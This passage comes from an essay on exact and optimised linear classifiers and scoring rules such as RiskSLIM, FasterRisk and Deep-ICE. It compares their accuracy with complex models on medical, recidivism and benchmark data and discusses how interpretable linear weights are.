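| Income | 32,561 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Mammogram | 961 | 0.832 | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0% |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0% |
| Rearrest | 22,530 | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.699 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 27.8% |
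| Telemarketing | 41,188 | 0.574 | 0.715 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 3.5% |

Plain rounding did badly on every data set, and on the telemarketing data it removed every feature from the final rule. RiskSLIM beat tuned rounding by an average of only 0.007. It was clearly better on the rearrest and spam data and equal or nearly equal on the other four data sets. The solver proved optimality on only two data sets. On the income data, tuned rounding reached a lower training loss than RiskSLIM (0.383 against 0.385), so the RiskSLIM rule was not optimal.

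The evidence for RiskSLIM is stronger on calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. Its average calibration error was lower than that of tuned rounding on four data sets, equal on one and higher on the rearrest data. On the mushroom data, for example, the error was 1.8% for RiskSLIM and 4.6% for tuned rounding. Unit weights were much worse, with errors of about 20% or more on four of the six data sets.

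On the rearrest data, RiskSLIM's rule adds one point each for two or more earlier arrests, five or more earlier arrests, an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and release at age 18 to 24. It subtracts one point for release at 40 or over. Since all the points are +1 or −1, this is a unit-weight rule. The optimisation mattered for the choice of features and for the constant, which sets the predicted risks. Unit weights on features chosen by ordinary logistic regression ranked prisoners just as well.

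Zeng and colleagues had used SLIM on a larger version of these data, which covered 33,796 prisoners for three years after their release in 1994. They predicted six outcomes, from any arrest (59% of prisoners) to arrest for murder or manslaughter (0.7%). Each rule used at most eight of 48 yes-or-no features. Predicting that nobody will be arrested for murder or manslaughter is 99.3% accurate, so they varied the relative weight of the two kinds of error and compared the resulting sets of rules. SVMs, boosting and ridge regression were about equally accurate, and SLIM often matched them. The records contained almost nothing about education, employment or family, which limits what any method could learn from them.

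### Predicting seizures under a doctor's conditions

The clearest gain over rounding comes from a problem with many restrictions. Ustun and Rudin used brain recordings of 5,427 intensive-care patients from 41 hospitals, with 87 features, to predict a seizure in the next 24 hours. One in eight patients had such a seizure. Their first RiskSLIM rule, 2HELPS2B, has six features and an AUC of 0.819. It gives two points for brief rhythmic discharges and one for each of the other five features, such as earlier seizures. A patient with only brief rhythmic discharges and earlier seizures scores 3, which means a 50% risk.

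The doctors then asked for a rule that used at most four features and met about 20 other conditions, such as not mixing two ways of recording the same frequency. RiskSLIM found the optimal rule in under 20 minutes.

| Model | Features | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without the conditions | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% |
| Logistic regression, at most four features | 4 | 0.742 | 4.4% |
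| Best tuned rounding, all conditions | 3 | 0.745 | 2.8% |
| RiskSLIM, all conditions | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |

Logistic regression with four features did no better than the rounded rule, even though its weights could be fractions, so rounding was not the main problem. The penalties that kept the regression short had selected or shrunk its features badly, which the exact search avoided. The certificate was also useful, because a hospital that saw only the rounded rule might have concluded that the conditions lowered the AUC by a tenth, when they lowered it by less than half that. A fifth feature would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but the doctors decided that it took too long to check.

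### Giving up the certificate

RiskSLIM's risks come in fixed steps. A score of 1 always means 73%, and a score of 2 means 88%, so a group with an 80% risk falls between them. FasterRisk removes this restriction by dividing the total by a multiplier before converting it to a risk. It also replaces the solver with a quicker search:

1. Add one feature at a time, keeping the ten best models at each size, with fractional weights between −5 and 5.
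2. Swap single features to collect other models whose loss is at most 30% higher.
3. Scale each model by 20 different multipliers and round the weights one by one, choosing at each step the weight and direction that keep a limit on the added loss lowest.

For the 80 patients, one of the multipliers would be about 2.96, which scales the fitted weights to 2.05, 1.03 and −6.16. These round to 2, 1 and −6, so the score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 6, and a score of 4 means a 79% risk.

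Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much rounding can increase the loss. This limit is zero when the scaled weights are already whole numbers and largest when they lie halfway between whole numbers. The proof covers only the rounding, so the first step is not guaranteed to find the best features.

In fivefold cross-validation, Liu and colleagues found that FasterRisk consistently had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM on both training and test data. FasterRisk finished within minutes, while RiskSLIM hit its 15-minute limit for models with more than four features on the income data, and with more than one on a set of credit applications whose features are highly correlated. Giving RiskSLIM an hour per run did not close the AUC gap. The comparison favours FasterRisk partly because its multipliers allow many more rules, and a good heuristic searching a wider class can beat the proven optimum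 of a narrower one. On the mushroom data, the published FasterRisk model has the same five features and points as the one RiskSLIM had certified as optimal.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that MIP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including gains from better hardware. They also describe a 2026 branch-and-bound method for graphics processors that handles sparse linear regression with up to 100,000 features. That problem has a squared loss and fractional weights, so the speed does not carry over directly to scoring rules with whole-number points. Vidal and Ferry still count scale among the main obstacles.

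### Do the rules hold up elsewhere?

With enough data, the optimised rules can be very stable. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) applied RiskSLIM to criminal records from Kentucky. For drug and violent offences within two years, all five cross-validation fits gave the same rule. But any two fits shared three-quarters of their training data, so some agreement was to be expected. Results vary more with less data. In the apnoea study, the rules detected between 55.5% and 68.8% of apnoea cases across the ten test sets.

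All these tests used cases from the same source as the training data. A positive prediction can be much less reliable in a new setting. Among the patients in the apnoea study, about 91% of those with a positive prediction had the condition. Ustun and Rudin put the number of Americans with apnoea at over 12 million, or about 4% of the population. If the rule found the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate in the general population, only about one in nine people with a positive prediction would have apnoea.

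## Whether linear models keep up with complex ones

In the sleep apnoea study, an SVM with a curved boundary found slightly fewer cases than ridge regression, a linear method, with about the same rate of false alarms. The more flexible boundary did not improve detection. The argument's fourth premise is that such results are common and that an exact linear classifier is nearly as accurate as the random forests, boosted trees and neural networks people would otherwise use.

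### Four sources of error

The error rate of a linear classifier f on new cases is the sum of four parts:

R(f) = R* + (R_lin − R*) + (R_exact − R_lin) + (R(f) − R_exact).

R* is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve, and it comes from noise in the outcomes. R_lin is the error rate of the best linear classifier, so R_lin − R* is the extra error from requiring a straight boundary. R_exact is the error rate of the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which differs from R_lin because the sample is finite. Any remaining error comes from imperfect optimisation.

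Exact search sets that last part to zero and doesn't change the other three. The last part can also be negative. On the Haberman data, for example, LDA had slightly higher test accuracy than ICE, the exact classifier.

Suppose a hospital records whether each patient takes drug A (a = 1) and drug B (b = 1). Patients who take exactly one of the drugs return, and patients who take both or neither do not. This is the four-corner pattern from the first section, known as XOR ("exclusive or"). To get all four groups right, a score w₀ + w₁a + w₂b would have to be positive for the patients who return and negative for the others. Then w₀ and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ would be negative, and w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂ would be positive. This is impossible because both pairs add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, which can't be both negative and positive. A line can get at most three of the four groups right, for example with the score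 a + b − 0.5.

If the groups are equally large and 10% of the patients in each have the opposite outcome, the best possible rule misclassifies 10% of patients. The best line misclassifies 30%, because it is wrong for 10% of patients in three groups and 90% in the fourth. In a large sample with exactly these proportions, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero and does no better than guessing.

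| Source of error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Noise | 10 |
| Straight boundary | 20 |
| Finite sample | about 0 |
| Imperfect optimisation | 20 |
| **Total for logistic regression** | **50** |

Exact fitting cuts the error rate substantially, from 50% to 30%, but 30% is still three times the minimum. A tree that splits on drug A and then on drug B reaches 10%. So does a linear classifier with the product ab as an extra feature and the score a + b − 2ab − 0.5. But someone has to think of adding that product, and 30 features have 435 such products, far too many for an exact search.

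A more flexible class of models lowers the error from restricting the boundary's shape but usually raises the error from finite data, and which effect is larger depends on the dataset. With five features, a hyperplane has a VC dimension of 6 and a quadratic boundary has one of 21. For the 72 patients in the Caesarian data, this difference raises the allowance for finite data in Vapnik's bound from 46 to 60 percentage points, ignoring its constant.

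### What He and Little's claim covers

He and Little write that if a data set is simple enough for a linear classifier to be accurate enough, "no other model can outperform the exact linear classifier". This is false on training data whenever the exact classifier makes avoidable errors, because a program that looks up each training case errs only when identical cases have different labels.

The claim is more plausible for new cases, but it holds only if the best possible rule is linear and the exact classifier has found it. In the earlier example where the probability of returning rises in a straight line with a risk score, the best possible rule is a threshold at zero. With 1,000 patients, though, the exact classifier's threshold is far enough from zero to add about a quarter of a percentage point of error on average, while a good smooth method adds less. Another model can therefore outperform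 the exact classifier even on data this simple.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. Besides the linear comparisons, He and Little tested quadratic classifiers fitted by ICE, but only against an SVM that also draws quadratic boundaries. Their linear and quadratic results, in per cent, allow a rough comparison of straight and more flexible boundaries.

| Data set | Linear, training | Quadratic, training | Linear, test | Quadratic, test |
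|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 77.35 | 77.35 | 74.39 | 73.68 |
| Caesarian | 81.75 | 78.95 | 61.33 | 86.66 |
| Cryotherapy | 95.49 | 92.96 | 83.33 | 94.44 |
| Voicepath | 96.93 | 97.12 | 97.59 | 96.45 |
| BT | 79.50 | 78.30 | 74.06 | 80.00 |
| Sepsis | 94.49 | 95.13 | 94.15 | 91.79 |

The quadratic classifier did better than the linear one on three test sets and worse on three. A quadratic boundary becomes a straight one when its extra weights are zero, so an exact quadratic classifier can't have lower training accuracy than an exact linear one on the same cases. Yet the quadratic classifier had lower training accuracy on Caesarian, Cryotherapy and BT, the three data sets where it did much better in testing. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of results use different splits of the data, and that the harder cases fell into the quadratic training sets. The quadratic classifiers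 were also probably not exact, because five features give 20 quadratic terms, and with 57 training patients an exact search would have to check about 10¹⁵ hyperplanes.

### Evidence that the gap is often small

The best-known argument for simple classifiers, Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), is older than ICE. Hand randomly selected ten data sets from a large collection of published results. For each, he compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) with the lowest error rate reported. The last column below gives LDA's share of the possible improvement over always predicting the most common class.

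| Data set | Best published error | LDA error | Always the most common class | LDA's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1.4% | 8.3% | 76.0% | 91% |
| Pima | 19.8% | 22.1% | 35.0% | 85% |
| House votes | 2.7% | 4.6% | 38.6% | 95% |
| Vehicle | 14.5% | 21.6% | 75.0% | 88% |
| Satimage | 8.5% | 16.0% | 75.8% | 89% |
| Heart | 14.1% | 14.1% | 56.0% | 100% |
| Splice | 3.3% | 5.7% | 47.5% | 95% |
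| Waveform | 0.35% | 0.4% | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| Led7 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Breast | 2.6% | 3.8% | 34.5% | 96% |

Hand attributes the pattern to diminishing returns. Suppose several features each have a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome and of 0.5 with one another. In a linear regression, the first explains 25% of the variation, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4, because each new feature mostly repeats information in the earlier ones. Simple models achieve the large early gains, so complex models add only the small later ones.

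The shares in the last column look high partly because the baseline is so poor. On average, LDA's error rate is 12.3% and the best published one is 9.4%, so LDA makes nearly a third more errors. On the segmentation data, it makes almost six times as many. Hand acknowledges this weakness in the measure. But the comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the lowest of many published error rates is partly due to luck. At least six of the data sets have more than two classes, so they do not quite match the problem that ICE solves.

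Hand argues that small differences in accuracy may disappear in practice, because new cases often come from a different population than the training data and the labels can be doubtful. The same argument applies to the gains from exact fitting. He also describes a "flat maximum effect", in which weights quite far from the best ones often predict almost as well. If so, a hospital that has chosen a linear model gains little from finding the best weights, just as it gains little from a more complex model.

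Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted much of this but not the conclusion. Friedman argued that later gains may be smaller because the easy ones come first, but they can still be important. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the ratio of two error rates might be a sensible measure for one of Friedman's examples, a classifier for zip codes. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of misread codes, even though almost all codes were already read correctly.

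### Clinical predictions

Medicine has many direct comparisons of linear and complex models because doctors have long used logistic regression. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies that compared logistic regression with trees, random forests, neural networks, SVMs and other methods on yes-or-no outcomes, and found that the other methods had no performance benefit. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 features, and eight patients with the outcome per feature. With so few, a flexible model may lose as much accuracy to overfitting as it gains from a better boundary.

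Later studies of single conditions mostly found the same. The table gives the AUC, the ranking measure used for the risk scores in the previous section.

| Prediction | Regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty in older people | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| No benefit from reopening an artery after a stroke | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Recovery after surgery for bleeding around the brain | 0.881 | 0.885 |

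Most of these comparisons are too small to show that the methods are equally good. In *Prediction of frailty in community older adults based on machine learning*, the regression figure comes from four models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.615 to 0.955. In the stroke review, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, the machine-learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and the regression models from 0.78 to 0.87. The wider range would fit a mixture of good models and overfitted ones. The exception, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, has only two machine-learning models, and its difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. All three reviews also pool models from different studies, so the patients differ as well as the methods.

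The last row comes from a single study, *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, which fitted every method to the same 78 patients and five features. The best method, XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, beat the worst, a random forest, by 0.015. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. Its authors therefore warn that the result doesn't show the methods are equivalent, but they still prefer logistic regression because it is simpler and was not detectably worse.

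### Why noise favours simple models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy generally requires complex models, a problem he called the "Occam dilemma". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed from experience. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. Separate adjustments for different groups of borrowers did not improve on his single scorecard, which slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin believes it is the norm for noisy data. In work that began in 2007, her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes and found that neither boosting nor SVMs improved on logistic regression.

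According to the theory behind this view, which she developed with Lesia Semenova and others, noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on test data. Analysts respond by choosing a smaller class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well, and Breiman's term "Rashomon" refers to these near-equal models. If simple functions can closely imitate the more complex ones, some of the good models will be simple.

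The two-drug example shows the strength and the limit of this theory. If a share q of patients have the opposite outcome, the best line's error rate exceeds the minimum by (1 − 2q)/4. The gap is 25 percentage points without noise, 20 when q is 10%, and 5 when q is 40%. Small samples shrink it further. With 40 patients, ten in each group, and q at 40%, the average error rate is about 45.3% for a tree that follows the majority in each group and about 46.7% for an exact line. A study of ordinary size could not detect this difference.

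With q at 10%, however, the same 40 patients are enough for the tree to reach almost 10%, while the line stays at about 30%. Noise is present here too, but a line can't approximate the pattern, so the theory's last condition fails. The theory shows when simple models should do well, but an analyst still has to try a more complex model to find out whether a particular data set meets the condition.

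### Linear models, additive models and short trees

The draft of He's thesis used Rudin's work to argue that linear models need not be less accurate than complex ones. Rudin's own conclusion is about a broader set of models. In a section titled "Linear Models are Too Simple", she writes that many noisy problems need more complexity, "but not much more". Her main examples are additive models and optimised trees that fit on a sheet of paper.

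An additive model has the score f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … plus a constant, where each f can be any curve, while a linear model allows only straight lines. The risk of reoffending, for instance, falls with age and then levels off, and Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or health care where a straight line suits age. An additive model can classify all seven points in the second section correctly by switching to positive at 2.5 and back to negative at 12.5. This would help on new cases if the negative at 20 is part of a pattern, but not if it is an accident.

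No kind of simple model is best for everything. Like a line, an additive model fails on the two-drug example because the scores of the two groups that return must add up to the same number as the scores of the two that don't. A short tree handles that example, but trees are inefficient for rules that count risk factors. A tree needs 462 endpoints to predict a return for anyone with at least five of ten risk factors, a rule that is trivial to write as a linear classifier.

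Whether a model is linear or additive also depends on the features. The apnoea rule gives two points for a body mass index of at least 30 and two more at 40. It is linear in these yes-or-no features, but the score rises in steps with body mass index, so the rule is an additive model of the original measurements. Hoadley's scorecards, which Rudin counts as additive models, are evidence for that kind of rule and not for a single weight on each raw measurement. Cutting measurements into steps can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost by using a straight boundary, but each step adds a feature to the exact search.

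Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable models on a much larger scale, using 137 data sets for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two classes. The models ranked clearly at predicting numbers, with explainable boosting machines (additive models built from small trees) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) generally ahead of linear models. On the two-class data sets, the researchers found no stable order among logistic regression, two kinds of additive model, greedy and optimised trees, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. They also could not reliably predict from a data set's properties which method would do best.

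One plausible reason for the contrast is that a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of the boundary. A linear model that badly misestimates the risk of the oldest patients loses no accuracy if it still puts them on the correct side, whereas every such error counts when the task is to predict a number.

The classification results are encouraging for linear models, since logistic regression was competitive without exact fitting. They also mean that an analyst who tries only linear models will sometimes miss a more accurate model that is also readable. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The study by Billa and colleagues included no random forests or large neural networks, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by insisting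 on a readable model.

### Images and text

All of this evidence concerns tables whose columns have a fixed meaning, such as age or the number of earlier admissions. In a photograph, what a pixel represents depends on where the objects are. If a chair moves slightly to the left, different pixels show it, but a linear classifier still gives each pixel the same weight. Edges are also hard to detect with a linear classifier, because two neighbouring pixels mark an edge when one is bright and the other dark, which is the XOR pattern again. Text has similar problems, because "good" means something different after "not".

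Rudin instead attributes the difference to noise. A photograph of a chair is always correctly labeled "chair", so a flexible enough model can in principle approach zero errors, but two patients with the same record can have different outcomes. Complex neural networks dominate work on images and language, but in her view they have not "made a dent" on many noisy tabular datasets. The two explanations are compatible. Images have both a low minimum error rate and patterns that linear models can't capture, so complex models have the most room to improve on linear ones there.

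### Training small networks exactly

If ordinary fitting holds linear models back, it may hold complex models back too. *Deep-ICE* tests this on small two-layer networks. Its experiments use a maxout network, which computes K weighted sums and takes the largest as its score. With two sums, it predicts positive if either is above zero. The sums a − b − 0.5 and b − a − 0.5, for example, solve the two-drug problem without a product feature. Because each sum defines a hyperplane, the search can build on ICE:

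1. List the hyperplanes that pass through D data points.
2. Form every set of K hyperplanes from the list.
3. Try every choice of positive and negative sides for each set, and keep the network with the fewest errors.

Reversing every hyperplane in a set changes the prediction only for cases on the positive side of all of them or the negative side of all of them, so the program can work out half of the choices in step 3 from the other half.

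The Voicepath data have 704 cases and two features, which gives 247,456 hyperplanes. These form about 31 billion pairs, each with four choices of sides, giving 122 billion networks. A program on a graphics processor searched them within minutes. Sets of three hyperplanes would give about 165,000 times as many networks, and the search would take months or years.

| Model on the Voicepath data | Ordinary fitting, training errors | Exact fitting, training errors |
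|---|---|---|
| One hyperplane | 23 (SVM) | 19 |
| Two hyperplanes | 25 (gradient descent) | 16 |

The network trained in the ordinary way makes 25 errors, more than the exact line, but this comparison doesn't support the case for simple models because the network was poorly trained. A network with two hyperplanes can copy any line by placing its second hyperplane far from the data. Gradient descent had left one hyperplane outside the data, where it did nothing. Exact fitting removed nine errors from the network and four from the line, which put the network ahead by three errors in 704. That lead is small, and it comes from training errors on one data set.

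The comparison on new cases covers 11 data sets. The table gives average test accuracy on ten of them, leaving out Caesarian, whose results are hard to reconcile with the ICE paper and would dominate the averages. He, Miao and Little used coresets for networks with two or three hyperplanes, so those results are not exact.

| Hyperplanes | Gradient descent | Search for the fewest errors | Lead (points) |
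|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 84.5% | 87.2% | 2.7 |

Directly minimising errors helped the small networks at least as much as it helped the linear classifiers, so the advantage is not limited to simple models. A straight boundary also seems to lose little accuracy here, since adding a second hyperplane gained less than a point on average and nothing on SS, the largest data set.

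On test data, a single line fitted by this search beat the two-hyperplane network trained by gradient descent in all 11 cases. In ten of them the network also had lower training accuracy, although it could have represented the same line. The networks were therefore weak competitors, and these results are little evidence of how a line would compare with a well-trained network with hundreds of units, or with a random forest. The coreset search also missed the best classifier on seven data sets, where three hyperplanes gave lower training accuracy than two, which could not happen with an exact search. The earlier doubts about how the final classifiers were chosen apply here too.

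Exact search is impractical for larger networks because its running time grows roughly as N^(DK+1), and faster still with more layers. Large networks often don't need it, because one that classifies every training case correctly already has the lowest possible 0-1 loss, however it was trained. Any errors it makes on new cases come from noise, the finite sample or the limits of the network. Exact optimisation matters most for models too restricted to fit the training data perfectly, such as lines, short trees and very small networks. The optimal trees that van der Linden and colleagues tested belong to this group, and they also did better than greedy trees of the same depth. An analyst who fits a line exactly because people can read it should therefore compare it with a short tree that has also been optimised exactly.

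## What an exact linear classifier lets people understand

The argument's last premise is that people can understand a linear classifier. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that such claims mean little until someone specifies the kind of understanding. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each feature and each weight has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency requires that people know how the fitting method will behave on data it has not yet seen.

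### Reading a weighted sum

The rule 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 from the scoring-rule example does well on the first two criteria. A patient with two earlier admissions and three regular medicines scores 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, so the rule predicts a return. If one of those admissions was really a day visit, the score drops to −1 and the prediction changes. The patient can check the inputs, redo the sum and ask why one admission counts as much as two medicines. Billa and colleagues class linear models as decomposable because the sign and size of a weight directly show a feature's contribution.

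Reading the weights can also expose faults that test accuracy hides. Lipton describes a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. Those patients died less often only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor would notice a negative weight on asthma at once, but testing the model on data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Rudin reports a similar benefit from the work on New York's manholes, where power engineers could follow the logistic regression models. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

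A readable rule is also easier to game. Lipton notes that Fair Isaac uses logistic regression to build credit scores and cites interpretability as a reason. An applicant who knows that the debt ratio matters can ask for a higher credit limit, which improves the ratio without making the applicant more able to repay a loan.

### What a proof of optimality adds

None of this requires a classifier with the fewest possible errors. The proof of optimality instead helps explain why a model performs poorly. The next table uses two earlier examples, the 80 patients in four groups and the two drugs with 10% of outcomes reversed.

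| Training error rate | 80 patients | Two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule of any kind | 20% | 10% |
| Best linear classifier | 20% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 50% |

For the two drugs, better fitting would remove 20 points, and no straight boundary could remove more. For the 80 patients, the best linear classifier already does as well as any rule can with the current features, so a neural network would not improve on it and only new features could.

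The top row comes from counting patients who have identical records but different outcomes. When features are finely measured, few patients share a record, so that count is a poor measure of noise. The minimum number of training errors for a linear classifier is still informative. Training errors tend to understate errors on new cases, so a high minimum is good evidence against linear classifiers, although a low minimum may be due to chance.

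The search doesn't always have to finish to show that no linear classifier is accurate enough. If a hospital can tolerate a 10% error rate and a mixed-integer solver has already proved that every linear classifier has an error rate of at least 15%, the hospital can stop the solver and look for other features or another kind of model.

When researchers don't know the optimum, they can blame a whole class of models for the failings of one method of fitting them. Rudin accuses Leo Breiman of making this mistake when he gave decision trees a B for prediction based on CART, which builds trees greedily. Someone who rejects linear classifiers because logistic regression did badly makes the same mistake. Vidal and Ferry recommend solving smaller problems exactly to measure how far the usual heuristics fall short.

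### When a linear model is hard to read

Lipton denies that linear models are inherently interpretable. With enough features, nobody can work through the sum, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. This objection mostly doesn't apply to exact classifiers, but only because finding them takes so much computation that the number of features has to be small. The six real data sets that He and Little solved exactly have between two and six features.

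Engineered features make the weights harder to interpret. The score a + b − 2ab − 0.5 solves the two-drug problem and gives drug A a weight of +1, but adding drug A lowers the score by 1 for a patient who already takes drug B. Exact quadratic classifiers have the same problem on a larger scale, since five features give them 20 weights. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks, which work on nearly raw inputs. In such cases the network's inputs may be easier to understand than the linear model's.

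Correlated features make individual weights unreliable even when every feature is simple. Suppose a hospital has two nearly identical counts of earlier admissions, x₁ and x₃, from different databases. The scores 2x₁, x₁ + x₃ and 5x₁ − 3x₃ then give nearly the same predictions, but someone reading the last one would conclude that admissions in the second database lower the risk. Ridge regression would divide the weight about equally between the two counts, but minimizing the 0-1 loss does not favor an equal split.

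Leaving out a feature can reverse the sign of another feature's weight. These invented figures illustrate this using Lipton's example of flu vaccination.

| Flu cases | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 18 of 90 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Younger people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 19 of 110 (17%) | 12 of 90 (13%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups. But older people catch flu more often and are more likely to be vaccinated, so a logistic regression without age gives vaccination a positive weight. Including age makes the weight negative.

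Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, list correlated features and feature scaling among several problems with interpreting linear models, and conclude that explaining simple models calls for the same treatment as explaining complex ones. That goes too far if the question is how the model reached a prediction, because anyone can still recompute the weighted sum, but it is a fair warning against treating the weights as facts about patients.

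### A large weight on an unrelated feature

A feature can have a large weight even when it has no relation to the outcome. Suppose a laboratory machine's readings drift from day to day. A patient's blood test, x₁, equals the true signal plus the drift, and the machine's reading of a blank sample, x₂, equals the drift alone. The true signal is +1 for patients who return and −1 for those who don't.

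| Patient | Returned? | Drift | Blood test (x₁) | Blank sample (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| B | yes | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| C | no | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | no | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The blank reading is 2 for one patient who returned and one who did not, and −2 for another such pair, so it cannot predict return by itself. Using the blood test alone misclassifies at least one of the four patients. The score x₁ − x₂ classifies all four correctly because subtracting the blank reading removes the drift. This score gives both features weights of the same size.

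Any other exact classifier would have the same problem. Classifying both patients B and C correctly requires w₁ + 2w₂ to be negative, and classifying both patients A and D correctly requires 3w₁ + 2w₂ to be positive. The weight on the blank sample must therefore be negative, with a magnitude between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the weight on the blood test.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about such misreadings. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, for example, needs to know where a mental function originates, and a weight that merely cancels noise could lead the surgeon to the wrong place. Their remedy is to look at how each feature varies with the model's score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in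 the Functional Connectome* applies this remedy to brain scans and explains it with a two-feature calculation much like this one. For the four patients, the covariance with the score is 1 for the blood test and 0 for the blank sample, which correctly shows that only the blood test is related to the outcome.

The weight of −1 still accurately describes the rule. An analyst who deleted the blank reading because it was unrelated to the outcome would make the predictions worse.

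### Do people use readable models better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a linear model's weights helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone got the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

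In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate on average than the participants were.

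The last apartments were chosen to make the model err. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the large weight on bathrooms made the model's price far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
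|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | first version | harmful |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before meeting the model | none found |
| 4 | 800 | half of them saw a warning about odd apartments | harmful without the warning, none found with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people busy with the weights overlook unusual apartments because of information overload. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the harm. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. The negative weight on the total number of rooms, which allowed for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, may have confused them.

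The participants were members of the public, and they estimated prices instead of choosing between two classes. A doctor who uses the same five-feature rule every day might do better. The experiments also gave some support for readability, since the researchers could design the trap apartments only because they could see the model's weight on bathrooms. Someone auditing a model could look for its weak points in the same way. Readability seems to help people who inspect a model beforehand more than those who consult it case by case, so a hospital might show its staff the prediction and a warning about unusual patients, and keep the weights one click away.

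### What exact fitting takes away

Minimising the 0-1 loss makes the weights harder to interpret in some ways. In a logistic regression, each weight measures a change in log-odds, so the weight of 0.69 on earlier admissions for the 80 patients means that each earlier admission doubles the odds of a return. The weights of an exact classifier have no such unit, because multiplying all of them and the constant by ten changes no prediction. They show only how features trade off against one another at the boundary. The classifier also gives no probabilities, so a score far from zero need not mean a confident prediction.

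Salih and Wang mention confidence intervals as a usual attraction of linear regression. The standard bootstrap gives invalid confidence intervals for an exact classifier. Econometricians have developed a modified bootstrap that gives valid ones, but it requires many exact searches.

The weights are also determined by very few cases, because ICE tests only hyperplanes that pass through D data points. On the Haberman data, three of the 283 patients fix all the weights of the returned hyperplane. The other patients influence which hyperplane the search selects, but only through the side of the boundary they fall on. In logistic regression, every patient's exact position affects the weights.

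The hospital's eight original patients show how loosely the data can determine an exact classifier. All three of these rules make the minimum of one error and predict the same outcomes for the eight patients:

- x₁ − 2.5, which ignores medicines
- x₁ + x₂ − 5, which gives an admission and a medicine equal weight
- x₁ + 3x₂ − 10.5, which gives a medicine three times the weight of an admission

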